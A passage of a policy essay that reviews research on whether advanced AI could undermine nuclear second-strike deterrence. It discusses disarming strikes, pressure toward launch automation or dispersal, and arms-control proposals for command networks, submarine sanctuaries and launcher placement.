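*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expects much more from AI but reaches a similar conclusion about a disarming strike. Attacks on leaders' successors and communications would probably delay retaliation by only minutes or hours, because the command network has many backups. Interceptors in orbit spend most of their time over the wrong part of the Earth, so the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18. Missile defense also would not stop a smuggled bomb, even if it worked perfectly against missiles.

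According to the essay, China could probably preserve its deterrent, because it has its own AI industry and could improve its nuclear weapons while they still deterred attack. Russia has little AI industry, so its economy and conventional forces might become obsolete while its nuclear weapons still worked. Smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm because they have fewer warheads for an enemy to find or intercept.

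#### A race between detection and repair

The strongest argument that deterrence could fail is that nuclear forces may change too slowly. The first of the new American Columbia-class submarines has been under construction since 2020 and should be ready in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a deterrent this slow to change might not keep up if AI accelerated science. On his blog, Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could be ready for a disarming strike within two to five years.

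But an attacker also has to build hardware, and a rival would notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit. Winter-Levy is more worried about software that makes better use of the satellite images and intercepted messages a country already collects. Such software could improve quickly, and the other side might not know. Even then, crews can change their routes or put out decoys much faster than a country can build a submarine. It is therefore plausible that trucks in garrison or submarines in shallow seas would be vulnerable for a time, but a country is unlikely to lose all its hidden forces at once.

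Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider whether nuclear deterrence will survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If deterrence holds, the first country to build AGI will not rule the world, although it may win more proxy wars. If deterrence fails, that country could threaten others with nuclear attack without fear of reprisal. They are unsure which is more likely, but note that nuclear weapons are old technology and that hackers cannot reach them directly through a network.

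### Would fear lead to automation or dispersal?

States may react to the possibility that AI will find their weapons long before it is able to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that they will move closer to hair-trigger alert, as in the spiral Schelling described. Goldstein and Salib add that a frightened state might authorize more people to launch, or build a dead hand system that fires unless someone sends an encrypted stop signal at regular intervals, much like the design Soviet planners rejected.

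AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to hand nuclear decisions to AI, because elected leaders would face a public outcry and dictators are even less willing to share power. In a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, not one project used AI for nuclear decisions. The most secret nuclear projects would not appear in published requests, however, which weakens this evidence. The argument about power is persuasive while the leader is alive, but a dead hand system takes effect only after the leader has lost control. Soviet leaders accepted a partly automatic one for that reason.

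Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that AI could also lead a country to automate its nuclear forces by making conventional wars much faster. The country might fear a sudden defeat that exposed its leaders to attack, and automate to guard against it.

Dispersal is the more likely first response because it is familiar and does not require a leader to give up control. But Winter-Levy points out that launchers driving faster will have more accidents, and that crews who use their radios less will be harder to control. A state might also combine dispersal with launch on warning, as China appears to be doing. Full automation would be a poor answer to fears about detection, because if an enemy has already found the launchers, a machine can save them only by firing before the attack arrives.

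### What rivals could agree not to do

Rivals could reduce these fears by agreeing to leave one another's retaliatory forces alone. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) doubts that Cold War treaties can be adapted to three major nuclear powers, but sees more promise in agreements about AI and nuclear weapons. It expects militaries to absorb AI slowly enough for such agreements to remain useful for years.

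#### Command systems

Iore points out in *Attacking the Brain* (2025) that no formal international agreement protects nuclear command systems. In 2014 Richard Danzig, of the Center for a New American Security, had already proposed that the United States, China and Russia promise not to attack each other's systems, according to Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018).

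NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) presents proposals from a dialogue between American and Russian experts. The experts wanted the two countries to neither spy on nor attack each other's nuclear command networks, because a defender who finds hostile software may not be able to tell whether it is meant for spying or for an attack. They also proposed that any cyber operation that could disrupt another country's nuclear forces should need approval from the person who can order a nuclear strike.

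The experts admitted that verifying compliance with a ban on hacking might be impossible. The approval rule is more practical because a country that adopts it reduces the risk of a reckless operation by its own officials, even if its rival does nothing. Satellites are also a difficulty because many serve both nuclear and conventional forces. RSIS (2025) expects Beijing to suspect that a promise not to attack them would mainly benefit the United States, the largest space power.

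Sharing warning data could also help a government recognise a false alarm. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would exchange data on missile launches around the clock, but disputes over taxes and legal liability, and later over missile defence, kept it from opening. The experts suggested an online version that could include China.

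#### Submarines

In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed limits on Western anti-submarine operations in northern waters. Regehr (2018), in *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic*, supports a modern version that would set aside areas where attack submarines would not follow missile submarines. He argues that if Russia believed its missile submarines were safe near home, it would have less reason to send them close to American or European coasts, where their missiles could strike with less warning. *Partitioning Nuclear Oceans* proposes surrounding each country's patrol area with internationally monitored picket lines.

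Linton Brooks, an American ambassador and former submarine commander, rejected such limits in 1993. He argued that no planner could expect to destroy a whole submarine force at once, and that losing boats one at a time over days or weeks would give leaders time to think. An attack on silos, by contrast, could destroy them all in minutes. He also thought that following Russian submarines in peacetime helped the United States learn how they normally behaved, which made it less likely to misread them in a crisis.

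Brooks's argument is convincing for a large fleet, but much less so for India, which has two or three missile submarines, or for China, which might have only a few at sea. The United States would also give up more than it gained militarily, since its own submarines hide in the open ocean and need no sanctuary. It may give up less than it seems, though. Regehr cites an assumption among planners that it takes five attack submarines to follow one missile submarine, so the whole American fleet of about 50 could follow only ten.

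A navy could secretly break the agreement, and navies with better submarines would be harder to catch. If the agreement collapsed, an enemy would also know to search the sanctuary. This risk matters less for Russia and China, whose missile submarines already stay mostly close to home.

#### Launchers near borders

A rule keeping land-based launchers away from borders would be easier to verify, because satellites can photograph the bases, as they did the probable Oreshnik site in Belarus. The rule would also avoid arguments about whether nearby missiles were meant for a first strike or for retaliation, since it would apply to both.

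Submarines would need a separate rule. Disarming Conflict's *Banning nuclear attack submarines from the Arctic* proposes that the United States and Russia keep their missile submarines away from each other's territory and make the missiles slower to launch. American submarines could stay thousands of kilometres further out and still reach their targets. But Russia could not confirm that they were keeping that distance without finding them, which would make them less secure.
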